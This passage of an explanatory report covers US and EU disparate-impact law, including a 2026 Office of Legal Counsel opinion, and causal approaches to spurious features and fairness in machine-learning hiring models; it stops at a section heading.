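The phrase "business necessity" suggests that an employer could not manage without the practice, while "job related" suggests a much weaker requirement. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion notes that Title VII defines neither term. The early cases do not settle how strict the requirement is either. *Griggs* refers to both business necessity and a manifest relationship to the employment, while *Dothard* refers to what is necessary to safe and efficient performance.

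*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) adopted a lenient version of the requirement. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were non-white and most of the better-paid staff were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison alone proved nothing about any hiring practice. It also said that a practice need only serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" and need not be essential. The employer had to produce some evidence of a justification, but the claimant had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. The majority feared that if practices were too hard to justify, employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

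Congress responded in 1991 with an Act that placed the burden of persuasion on the employer. It also said the Act was meant to codify business necessity and job relatedness as the Court had explained them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Since those decisions contain both strict and mild language, each side could claim that Congress had adopted its reading.

In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied a strict standard. The city's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. Across three rounds of hiring, about 12 percent of women passed, compared with almost 60 percent of men. Nobody doubted that police officers sometimes have to run. The authority argued, roughly, that fitter officers do better, so a high standard produces a better force. The court held that the cutoff had to measure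 the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job. Otherwise an employer could defend almost any cutoff by arguing that more of a useful ability is always better.

A dissenting judge thought this too demanding where public safety was at stake. But when the case returned to the same court in 2002, the transit authority won under the strict standard. It presented evidence that people who passed the run met the job's physical standards 70 to 90 percent of the time, while those who failed met them 5 to 20 percent of the time. So an employer can meet the standard, at least when it has good data and the job is physical.

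*Lanning* raises a question that the earlier cases barely addressed, which is how much weight a relevant feature should have. Everyone agreed that aerobic fitness was relevant to the job, but they disputed how much of it the job required. Hiring models often have no cutoff. They rank applicants and the employer starts at the top, so the idea of a "minimum qualification" doesn't obviously apply. The Guidelines warn that evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not be good enough to justify ranking. An employer that ranks applicants has to show that higher scores go with better work all the way up the scale.

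Under the European Union's equality directives, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The test goes back to *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), about a department store that excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The employer has to prove necessity, so a less harmful alternative counts against its justification from the start, whereas an American claimant has to raise the alternative after the employer has justified the practice. In *Kalliri* (2017), the European Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that police recruits of either sex be at least 1.70 metres tall. It accepted that some police work requires physical aptitude but doubted that this aptitude depends on height, and it suggested physical tests instead, much as the US Supreme Court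 had done forty years earlier in *Dothard*.

### The Justice Department's narrow reading

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Office considers a practice justified if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It treats background checks, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as "presumptively job-related", and says that only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.

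The Office argues that the Constitution bars government from pressuring private employers to make decisions by race, just as it bars government from making such decisions itself. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. If justifying a requirement is expensive and uncertain, an employer's safest course is to monitor disparities and adjust its hiring until they disappear. To avoid that result, the Office reads the doctrine as a way to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination, a phrase it takes from a concurring opinion by Justice Scalia. On this view, a large disparity suggests a discriminatory motive only when it has no sensible business explanation.

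The validation rules fail for the same reason. The Office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and concludes that an employer who meets these requirements has done far more than the statute demands. It also objects that an employer often cannot know whether it needs a validation study until it has analysed its hiring by race.

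The best evidence for the Office's account of the incentives is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White candidates had done better on a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results itself violated Title VII. The case shows that the pressure exists, but also that the law already addressed it, since the Court allowed race-conscious action only where the employer had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

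Former leaders of the EEOC published a rebuttal on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarised in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that the established reading pushes employers to make decisions based on race. *Ricci* provides some evidence of this, but only from one city's conduct in one dispute.

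The presumption of job relatedness is the hardest part of the opinion to reconcile with the statute. The 1991 Act requires the employer to *demonstrate* that a practice is job related, and the Office itself recounts that Congress overrode *Wards Cove* on who has to persuade the court. Presuming that tests and diplomas relate to the job shifts most of that burden back to the claimant. The Office answers that a court should prefer any fairly possible reading that avoids a constitutional conflict. That argument depends on whether the conflict is real and whether "demonstrate" allows such a reading.

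*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the opinion. The Court struck down a diploma requirement and a general intelligence test, and both kinds of requirement are on the Office's list of those presumed to relate to the job. The opinion responds that Duke Power's conduct carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given its segregated workforce and when it introduced the tests. This is a fair reading of the history, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent, and still ruled against it.

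The Office also makes it harder for a claimant to establish an alternative practice at the last step of a case. It requires the claimant to prove that the alternative would be equally effective, counting cost and other burdens, and holds that a reasonable doubt about effectiveness or burdens should be resolved in the employer's favour. The words "equally effective" are in square brackets in its summary of the statute because the Office added them. They come from *Wards Cove* and from a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined. But on alternatives, the Act refers courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

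Suppose the repair company's use of postcode lowers the scores of applicants from one ethnic group. Under *Lanning*, the company would need evidence that living close to customers is necessary to do the job properly. Under the Office's reading, it would probably be enough to say that nearby technicians reach urgent jobs sooner. This reading is less strict than the predictive view because a plausible connection requires no data, so a feature could pass even if it predicted nothing among new applicants.

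Searching for hidden motives also works badly for trained models. A pointless requirement that keeps out one group is a clue to the motives of the manager who insists on it, but there may be no motive behind a pointless feature that a training algorithm picks up from old records. On the reading in *Griggs*, the doctrine exists to remove arbitrary barriers like this one, even when nobody intended them. On the Office's reading, the feature would create liability only if it had no plausible link to the job, or if the company refused an alternative that cost it nothing.

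Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends the broader reading for this reason. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC and one of those behind the July rebuttal, warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Burrows applies the same test to a résumé-scoring machine as to any other screen, asking "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

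### What the opinion binds

An opinion of this kind is legal advice within the government. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* describes its core function as providing "controlling advice to Executive Branch officials". Lawyers have disagreed about which agencies this opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* holds that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says that it binds every federal agency. The Office's description of its role favours the wider reading, and so does the fact that OPM, the government's personnel office, changed its rules to conform to the opinion without having requested it.

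The opinion does not bind courts or amend Title VII, and private claimants and state agencies can still bring cases, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reported. The Justice Department overstated the opinion's effect when it announced that businesses could now use aptitude tests and background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because outcomes differ between groups. In federal enforcement, the opinion mostly confirmed existing policy. The EEOC had already stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to National Law Review, and on 4 June it had issued a plan that put intentional discrimination first.

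The opinion also does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. In May 2025, a federal judge in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed as a group on a claim of disparate impact by age in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applications.

The agencies have begun to dismantle the Guidelines. OPM's rule removes every mention of them from federal hiring regulations and took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The rule still requires federal hiring practices to relate to the job and rest on sound job analysis. Federal recruiters must therefore still do much of what the Guidelines call for, but the requirement is no longer linked to group disparities.

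*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) describes two parts of the EEOC's withdrawal. The first would rescind the framework for validation. In July the agency projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The second, which must first go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records of selection procedures and their results by race, sex and ethnicity. On 24 June the White House's regulatory office had approved that record-keeping until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). By October the proposed rescission of the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Later that month the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect.

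Rescinding the Guidelines would take away an accepted way for employers to meet their statutory duty to justify a practice. The SIOP (2025) brief, from the professional society of the psychologists who design selection tests, urges the government to keep the Guidelines for that reason, and calls job analysis and validation sound practice whatever the law requires. The society's members earn their living from validation, but that does not undermine the point about legal uncertainty. According to National Law Review, courts may continue to use the same principles because they reflect decades of research and Supreme Court precedent. It advises employers to keep their validation records.

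## The causal view of shortcuts

A validation study can show that a feature predicted good performance among the people an employer studied, but it may not show whether the feature will still predict it for next year's applicants or at a new branch in another city. On the causal view, a feature belongs to a task if its link to the label holds under the changes that leave the task the same. When the task is recognizing cows, shape passes this test and grass fails, because a cow that walks onto a beach is still a cow and keeps its shape, but it is no longer standing on grass.

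On the causal view, any case that could arise matters, however rare it is now, whereas on the predictive view only the cases a model will actually encounter matter.

### Diagrams and interventions

A *causal diagram* consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Bell and Wang illustrate the idea with the moon. Its phase affects the tidal range, which is the difference between high and low water, and also affects how bright the night is:

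tidal range ← phase of the moon → brightness of the night

The tide and the brightness have no arrow between them, but they are correlated because they share a cause, called a *confounder*.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On a popular account of causation, A causes B if intervening on A changes B. For example, lighting a beach with floodlights at night intervenes on its brightness but doesn't move the water.

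A diagram can also come with equations, one for each variable, that give its value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the rest alone. Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example in which X₁ is a cause of the outcome Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

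If σ² is 10, the best linear prediction of Y from both features is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂. It relies mainly on the effect, X₂, because X₂ is a close copy of Y, and its average squared error is about 0.9. The best rule using X₁ alone has an average squared error of 10. If σ² rises to 20, the best weights for the two features become 0.05 and 0.95, while the best rule using X₁ alone stays the same.

The effect, X₂, is by far the better feature as long as nobody intervenes on it. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the rule that uses both features predicts that Y is about 909,000, while the error of the rule that uses only the cause doesn't change. Even adding 3.4 to every value of X₂, which is less than its normal standard deviation of 4.6, is enough to make the rule that uses only the cause more accurate.

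### Core and spurious features

The simplest formal version of the view compares training with deployment. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part using conditional independence. Two variables are independent *given* a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of them reveals nothing about the other. The spurious part must meet two conditions:

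- in training, it is not independent of the label given the core part;
- in deployment, it is independent of the label given the core part.

The cow and camel example in the earlier table fits this definition, because the background provided information beyond the animal's shape in training but not in deployment.

Tanaka and colleagues chose a problem where they knew exactly which changes to the input don't affect the correct answer, which is rare. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. Both algorithms only compare heights, so stretching or squeezing the vertical scale doesn't affect their behavior as long as the order of the heights stays the same. A model that relies only on what matters to the algorithms should therefore make the same predictions on a stretched landscape.

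A model trained on a standard set of landscape measurements did much worse on stretched landscapes than on ordinary ones. Its R², the share of the variation in results that it accounted for, was 0.85 on ordinary test landscapes and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model limited to measurements that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. When the researchers computed all the measurements from the rank order of the heights, the score was 0.66 on both. Someone who ran only the ordinary test would have chosen the first model, which relied on the shortcut.

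The definition misses some spurious features because it requires the spurious part to be uninformative in deployment. Suppose most cows in deployment stand on sand and most camels on grass. The background is still informative, but in the opposite direction, so the definition doesn't class it as spurious. Yet a model that learned "green means cow" would do worse than guessing. A better definition would class a feature as spurious if its relationship with the label changes between training and deployment.

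### Learning from several environments

Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on that requirement. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, but this method keeps it in separate *environments*, such as the countries where people took the photographs. If 80 percent of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 percent in another's, the difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

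*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every environment. A representation that includes the grass fails, because the best classifier would give grass more weight in the second country than in the first. Let R_e be the average error in environment e, Φ the representation and w the classifier. IRM minimises the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the environments, subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment separately. This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means solving another minimisation problem for each environment. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would reduce the error in any one environment.

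They tested it on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that reads the digit perfectly is right 75 percent of the time. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test. A model that follows the colour is therefore more accurate in training than one that reads the digit, but it is wrong on 90 percent of the test images.

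IRM needs environments in which the correlation between the shortcut and the label differs. If the share of cows on grass were 90 percent in both countries, the data would provide no evidence against relying on grass. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also describes a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse.

### Naming what should not matter

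*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach that needs data from only one environment, but the developer has to name the thing that should not influence the model. Call it Z, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else unchanged. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, if Z is the type of cuisine, a model that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

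Rewriting a whole review with the opposite sentiment is much harder than swapping one word, and nobody can observe what its author would have written in that case. Veitch and colleagues therefore proved that any invariant model must show a statistical pattern that developers can check for in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

Suppose a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review "helpful". Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. The developer doesn't want the prediction to depend on sentiment, but people who buy books may write happier reviews and also vote more generously, which would correlate sentiment with votes through a shared cause. An invariant model's scores must be independent of sentiment, which means happy and unhappy reviews must receive the same distribution of scores.

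Now suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of the review. The reviewer's opinion comes first, so the label causes the text. If the developer doesn't want the film's genre to matter, the model's scores must be independent of genre *given the rating*. Among films with four stars, comedies and romances must receive the same spread of scores, but if comedies are worse overall, their scores can be lower overall. The same signature applies to some problems where the text causes the label, if the unwanted correlation comes from how someone selected the data.

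When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, each signature matches a well-known definition of fairness. The signature for helpful votes is *demographic parity*, under which every group receives the same distribution of scores. The four-fifths rule is a rough check for something similar. The signature for star ratings is *equalized odds*, under which people with the same true outcome receive the same distribution of scores whatever their group. The two definitions generally conflict. If 60 percent of one group of applicants and 40 percent of another would become good technicians, a perfect model satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues suggest that the causal structure could determine which definition to use, but they leave open whether that would be ethically sound. A further question is which paths from a protected attribute to a decision are acceptable.

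Choosing the wrong signature can do harm. In one experiment, the model predicted from a review whether the product was clothing, so the label caused the text. Sentiment was not supposed to affect the prediction, but training the model towards the signature for the other causal direction made it more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

Even the right signature is only partial evidence, because a model can have it without being invariant. Invariance can also be too strict a requirement. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere.

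### Words that matter only in context

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that researchers have used the word "spurious" for two very different kinds of feature. The first kind is irrelevant to the label. For example, the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would be just as positive with any other director's name. The second kind is necessary for the label but not sufficient. For example, when a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. This contradiction depends on the word "not", but many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything.

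They express the difference with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. The director's name scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model has to use it, but only together with the rest of the sentence.

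Joshi and colleagues then removed features from a language model's representation, much as Elazar and colleagues had done with BERT. They had added two exclamation marks to some training sentences as an irrelevant feature, and removing information about the marks made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply on the examples they measured when they removed information about how many words the two sentences shared, which is a necessary feature.

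One of their artificial tasks shows why judging features one at a time doesn't work. Each input is a string of symbols, and the label is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the first two symbols match, or the symbol "2" appears somewhere. In balanced data, the presence of a "2" has no correlation with the label, yet removing it always flips the label. The test of whether a relationship survives change therefore has to apply to combinations of features. For example, the correlation between "not" and contradiction may vary widely between collections of sentences, while the way "not" combines with the rest of a sentence stays the same.

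A model that understands both sentences can pass the tests of both Joshi and colleagues and Veitch and colleagues, although the two groups seem to disagree about negation. Veitch and colleagues used it as an example of something that should *not* influence a model. In their data, people had written sentences to order, and those who had to write a contradiction often used a negation. Training the model towards the right signature improved its accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The two tests involve different interventions. Joshi and colleagues delete "not" from a finished sentence, which changes the correct answer. Veitch and colleagues change whether the writer intended to use a negation, and the writer then finds another way to contradict the first sentence, so the correct answer stays the same.

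### Features that are not causes

On the causal view, a legitimate feature does not have to cause the label, though people often assume it does. Arjovsky and colleagues may encourage this assumption when they state that a predictor is invariant across all environments only if it uses nothing but the direct causes of the outcome. Their set of environments includes every possible intervention on the other variables, even one that sets a symptom to a million. If fewer changes are possible, an invariant predictor can use more features.

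Bell and Wang note that a model could predict the tides reasonably well from brightness at night, even though brightness does not cause tides. The model would have to learn that the tidal range is large on both the brightest and the darkest nights, since spring tides come at full moon and new moon. The prediction fails when something other than the moon changes the light, such as cloud or new street lamps.

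Medicine depends on features of this kind, because symptoms are effects of disease. Pneumonia causes the cloudy patches on an X-ray, so a detector limited to the causes of pneumonia could not use them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, draw a diagram for skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones, so a model that relies on it may fail when moved to another population. If the other symptom looks the same in every population, a model can use it along with the causes and will predict better than from the causes alone.

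They also give a general rule for choosing features when the diagram is complete and no hidden variable affects several of the others. The developer should drop any effect of the label that shifts between the two populations, along with everything downstream of it, and keep the rest. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) finds that some people who build clinical prediction models keep only the causes of an outcome, while others keep its effects as well.

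The direction of the causal arrow is not enough to tell whether a feature is a shortcut. In X-rays of collapsed lungs, the chest tube and the lung's appearance are both effects of the disease, but the tube's link with the disease depends on how soon a doctor treats the patient, while the lung looks collapsed either way.

In the hiring example, skill causes both a high score on the repair company's bench test and good work, just as the moon causes both the tide and the light. The score does not cause good work, so a rule that allowed only causes would exclude the feature that looks most legitimate.

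### When people know how they are scored

A feature that does not cause the outcome is especially likely to stop predicting it when the people it describes can change the feature and have a reason to. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 applicants to the repair company would make good technicians. Of these, 80 restore old radios, as do 30 of the other 600. An applicant who lists the hobby therefore has a 73 percent chance of being good, compared with 40 percent for all applicants. Applicants then learn that the hobby raises the score, and half of those who don't have it add it to their résumés. Now 240 good applicants and 315 others list it, and the chance falls to 43 percent.

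This is the same intervention on X₂, but the applicants make it themselves. The company's old records don't show it, because nobody had a reason to claim the hobby when the company collected them, so no test on those records would reveal the problem. The web browser that predicted how long employees stayed is even easier to change, since anyone can install one.

Features that cause good performance are more likely to stay predictive when applicants try to raise their scores. An applicant who takes a course on circuits to raise the score may become a better technician, and if so, knowledge still predicts performance. The bench test falls in between, because practising repairs improves both the score and the work, but memorising the three faults that the company always uses improves only the score. The company can defend the test by changing the faults, but it has no similar defence for the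 hobby.

A change that affects everyone equally does less damage. If coaching raised every applicant's test score by ten points, the ranking would stay the same and the company would hire the same people. The harm comes when only some applicants know what to change or can afford to change it.

### The missing diagram

To apply this, the developer needs to know the causal diagram, or at least which of its links will hold in a new setting. Kostin and colleagues say that researchers rarely know the whole diagram in advance, and that they cannot tell from data from the original setting alone, however much they have, which features will remain stable in a new one. Data from several settings help, but only with the differences that occur among those settings.

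Programs that try to infer the causal diagram from data have not done so reliably. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), applied three of them to datasets about people, such as records of income and health. The first found causes of the outcome in four of fourteen tasks, the second in one of fourteen, and the third in one of six. The first also listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment, though weeks worked is more plausibly a result.

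A few labelled cases from the new setting can make up for some of what the developer doesn't know. If the developer in the skin cancer example is unsure whether the second symptom shifts, they can train one model with it and one without, then compare the two on patients from the new population. Kostin and colleagues proved, for linear models, that the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the two models. With fewer patients, no method can reliably pick the better model. Knowledge of causes therefore helps most when the shift is large. When the shift is small, the developer may not be able to tell which model is better, but the choice also matters less.

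### Invariance methods against ordinary training

Methods based on the causal view have mostly failed to beat ordinary training on realistic data. In the broadest comparison, Nastl and Hardt took 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several settings. They used existing research to sort each task's features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase weight.

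In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every feature were at least as accurate in the new setting as the models trained only on causes, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the models trained only on causes did little more than give the most common answer every time. In all five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting. On the eight tasks with enough data to run IRM and similar methods, none of these methods did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

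Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report a more recent comparison in *When Shifts Happen*, using the same three sets of features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in new environments.

| Method | Causes only | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst-off group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
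| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (penalises error that varies between environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

In another of their experiments, an ordinary network was right 80.9 percent of the time in new environments and IRM 65.5 percent. IRM lost slightly less accuracy between environments (2.2 percentage points, against 2.8), but it had started 16 points behind, and stability is not useful when a method predicts poorly everywhere.

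Results on images are similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that most current methods do about as well as ordinary training on two widely used benchmark collections, but it reports gains for its own method, which also draws on causal ideas.

Abbavaram and colleagues blame hidden confounders. If an unmeasured variable affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs from place to place, even the link between a true cause and the outcome can shift. Extra features help because they carry some information about the hidden variable.

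Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets in which Nastl and Hardt had found the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled as causes had unstable links with the outcome. In the income data, for instance, the links for place of birth and race changed considerably between settings, while those for many non-causal features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues then generated artificial data in which they could reverse the links between the non-causal features and the outcome. The model with all the features performed better when those links held, and the model with only the cause performed better when they were reversed.

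This reply defends the theory but makes it somewhat less useful. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly argue that a benchmark can test causal methods only if its spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new setting. The condition is fair, but a developer choosing features today doesn't know whether the next setting will meet it. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory too, and conclude that its defenders must now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

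The results are strong evidence against using only causes, at least for data like this, where settings differ moderately and many important variables are missing. They are weaker evidence against the causal view itself, which accepts stable effects and rejects unstable causes. These datasets contained roughly that mix of features. The benchmarks also measure average accuracy in a few existing settings, whereas the argument for relying on causes is that doing so limits the damage in the worst setting that could arise.

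### Which changes count

Even a complete causal diagram would not show which changes leave the task unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues rule out changes to how the outcome arises, because these would make prediction impossible. They allow almost any other change, and mention switching off the sun as an example. Few developers need a model that can handle such a change, and a model built to work under every allowed change would have to give up most of its useful features. Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst has to judge, for each problem, whether a dependency is spurious. Using genre to predict a film's rating may be reasonable in one application and not in another.

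The repair company has to make the same judgement about postcodes. If it will only ever hire in one city, the link between living nearby and reaching urgent jobs sooner may hold for decades, so the postcode passes. It fails if opening a branch in another city counts as the same task, because the old postcodes don't show who lives near the jobs there, while travel time still predicts who can reach them sooner.

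A link can also survive for a bad reason. Suppose that supervisors in every city give lower ratings to technicians from one ethnic group, whatever the quality of their work. An applicant's ethnicity, or any proxy for it, would then predict ratings in every branch and every year. Ethnicity would also be a cause of the rating, because changing a supervisor's belief about a technician's ethnicity would change the rating. The company can exclude ethnicity on causal grounds only if it counts the end of that prejudice among the changes that leave the task the same. It will do that only if it has already decided that the task is to find good technicians, not to predict their ratings.

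## Business necessity as a set of permitted causal paths

Causal diagrams can also express the legal defence of business necessity. Researchers who do this trace every path by which a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, can affect a decision. The defence then becomes a list of *permitted paths*, which an employer may leave open because they run through something the job requires.

The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. A diagram of the case has two paths:

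sex → admission

sex → choice of department → admission

If an admissions officer marks women down, sex affects the admission decision directly, and nobody defends that path. Most people who have analysed the case accept the path in which sex affects the decision through the applicant's choice of department.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call the choice of department a *resolving variable*, meaning one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a causal path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until a resolving variable blocks it. Requiring that there be no unresolved discrimination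 is a causal counterpart of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds when the true outcome is the only one.

The benevolent viewpoint instead accepts every path unless it runs through a *proxy*. Kilbertus and colleagues use the word more narrowly than most, to mean an effect of the attribute, such as a person's name, that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A score R is free of *proxy discrimination* if intervening on the proxy P does not change the distribution of scores, that is, if P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′, where "do" marks an intervention.

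Deleting a proxy from the model's inputs does not always remove its influence. Suppose a technical college raises the test scores of people who live near it by 0.3 points for every point on a postcode index. A model given only the test score still passes that advantage on. To cancel it, the model has to subtract 0.3 times the index from each test score, so it needs the postcode as an input. Whether it should cancel the advantage is less clear, because the higher scores may reflect repair skills the college taught.

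The sceptic's rule can require a model to use the protected attribute itself. Kilbertus and colleagues find that a model generally needs this input to cancel the unresolved influence on a feature while keeping the resolved influence. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or sex, so an employer may be unable to use this correction.

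They also prove that no statistical test on the data alone can determine in general whether a score shows unresolved discrimination. The proof uses two diagrams that generate identical data. In one, the attribute influences a resolving variable, and the best score uses only that variable. In the other, the best score adds the attribute directly to a different feature, and the sum always equals the resolving variable. Such an exact match would be a strange coincidence in nature, but it is less strange in a score, because somebody builds the score as a formula from features.

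### The standard fairness model

A full diagram of a hiring process could have hundreds of arrows. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, offer a template, the *standard fairness model*, that sorts the variables into a few groups. Besides the protected attribute, the outcome and the prediction, it has *mediators*, such as education, which the attribute may influence, and confounders, such as age, which may be correlated with the attribute but are not effects of it. The gap between two groups' predictions then has three parts:

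- the *direct* effect, which goes from the attribute to the prediction without passing through any other variable in the model;
- the *indirect* effect, which runs through the mediators;
- the confounded effect, which they call *spurious* and which runs through the confounders.

To calculate the direct effect, the analyst changes a person's group but holds the mediators at the values they would have had without the change. If the template is right and there are no hidden common causes, the analyst can estimate all three parts from ordinary data.

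Someone still has to classify each variable as a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, but housing discrimination can affect where people live, which would make postcode a mediator. If a company's defence covers confounded effects but not indirect ones, whether it may use postcode depends only on how postcode is classified.

The causal model represents the business necessity defence as a list of permitted effects, called the *business necessity set*. Earlier methods required the forbidden paths to carry no effect but put no limit on the permitted ones. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) require a permitted path to carry exactly as much of a difference into the prediction as it carries into the true outcome.

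Permitting no causal paths leads to demographic parity, while permitting all of them leads to *predictive parity*, under which people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. A model that correctly estimates those chances from all the variables satisfies predictive parity without any constraint, so requiring it doesn't rule out any path.

### Weak and strong business necessity

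A company usually has to turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, which can widen a gap between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company where, based on past records, women have a 49 percent chance of being hired and men a 51 percent chance. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 50 percent, it hires all the men and none of the women, so a gap of 2 percentage points becomes a gap of 100.

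They define weak and strong business necessity by how much of this enlargement each allows. Let Y be the true outcome, S the score and t the cutoff. The *margin complement* M is the amount that the cutoff adds to the score, so M = 1 − S for people at or above t and M = −S for people below it. In the example, M is 0.49 for every man and −0.49 for every woman. Let CE(V) be the effect of the protected attribute on a variable V along one path (direct, indirect or confounded). The requirements are:

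- for a path outside the business necessity set, CE(S) = CE(M) = 0;
- for *weak business necessity*, CE(S) = CE(Y) and CE(M) = 0;
- for *strong business necessity*, CE(S) = CE(Y), with no constraint on CE(M).

Strong necessity is therefore the more generous definition for the employer. Both definitions assume that the path is already permitted, whereas the courts have argued about what an employer must prove for it to be permitted, so the names do not correspond to the strict and lenient readings of Title VII.

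### The technicians' scores

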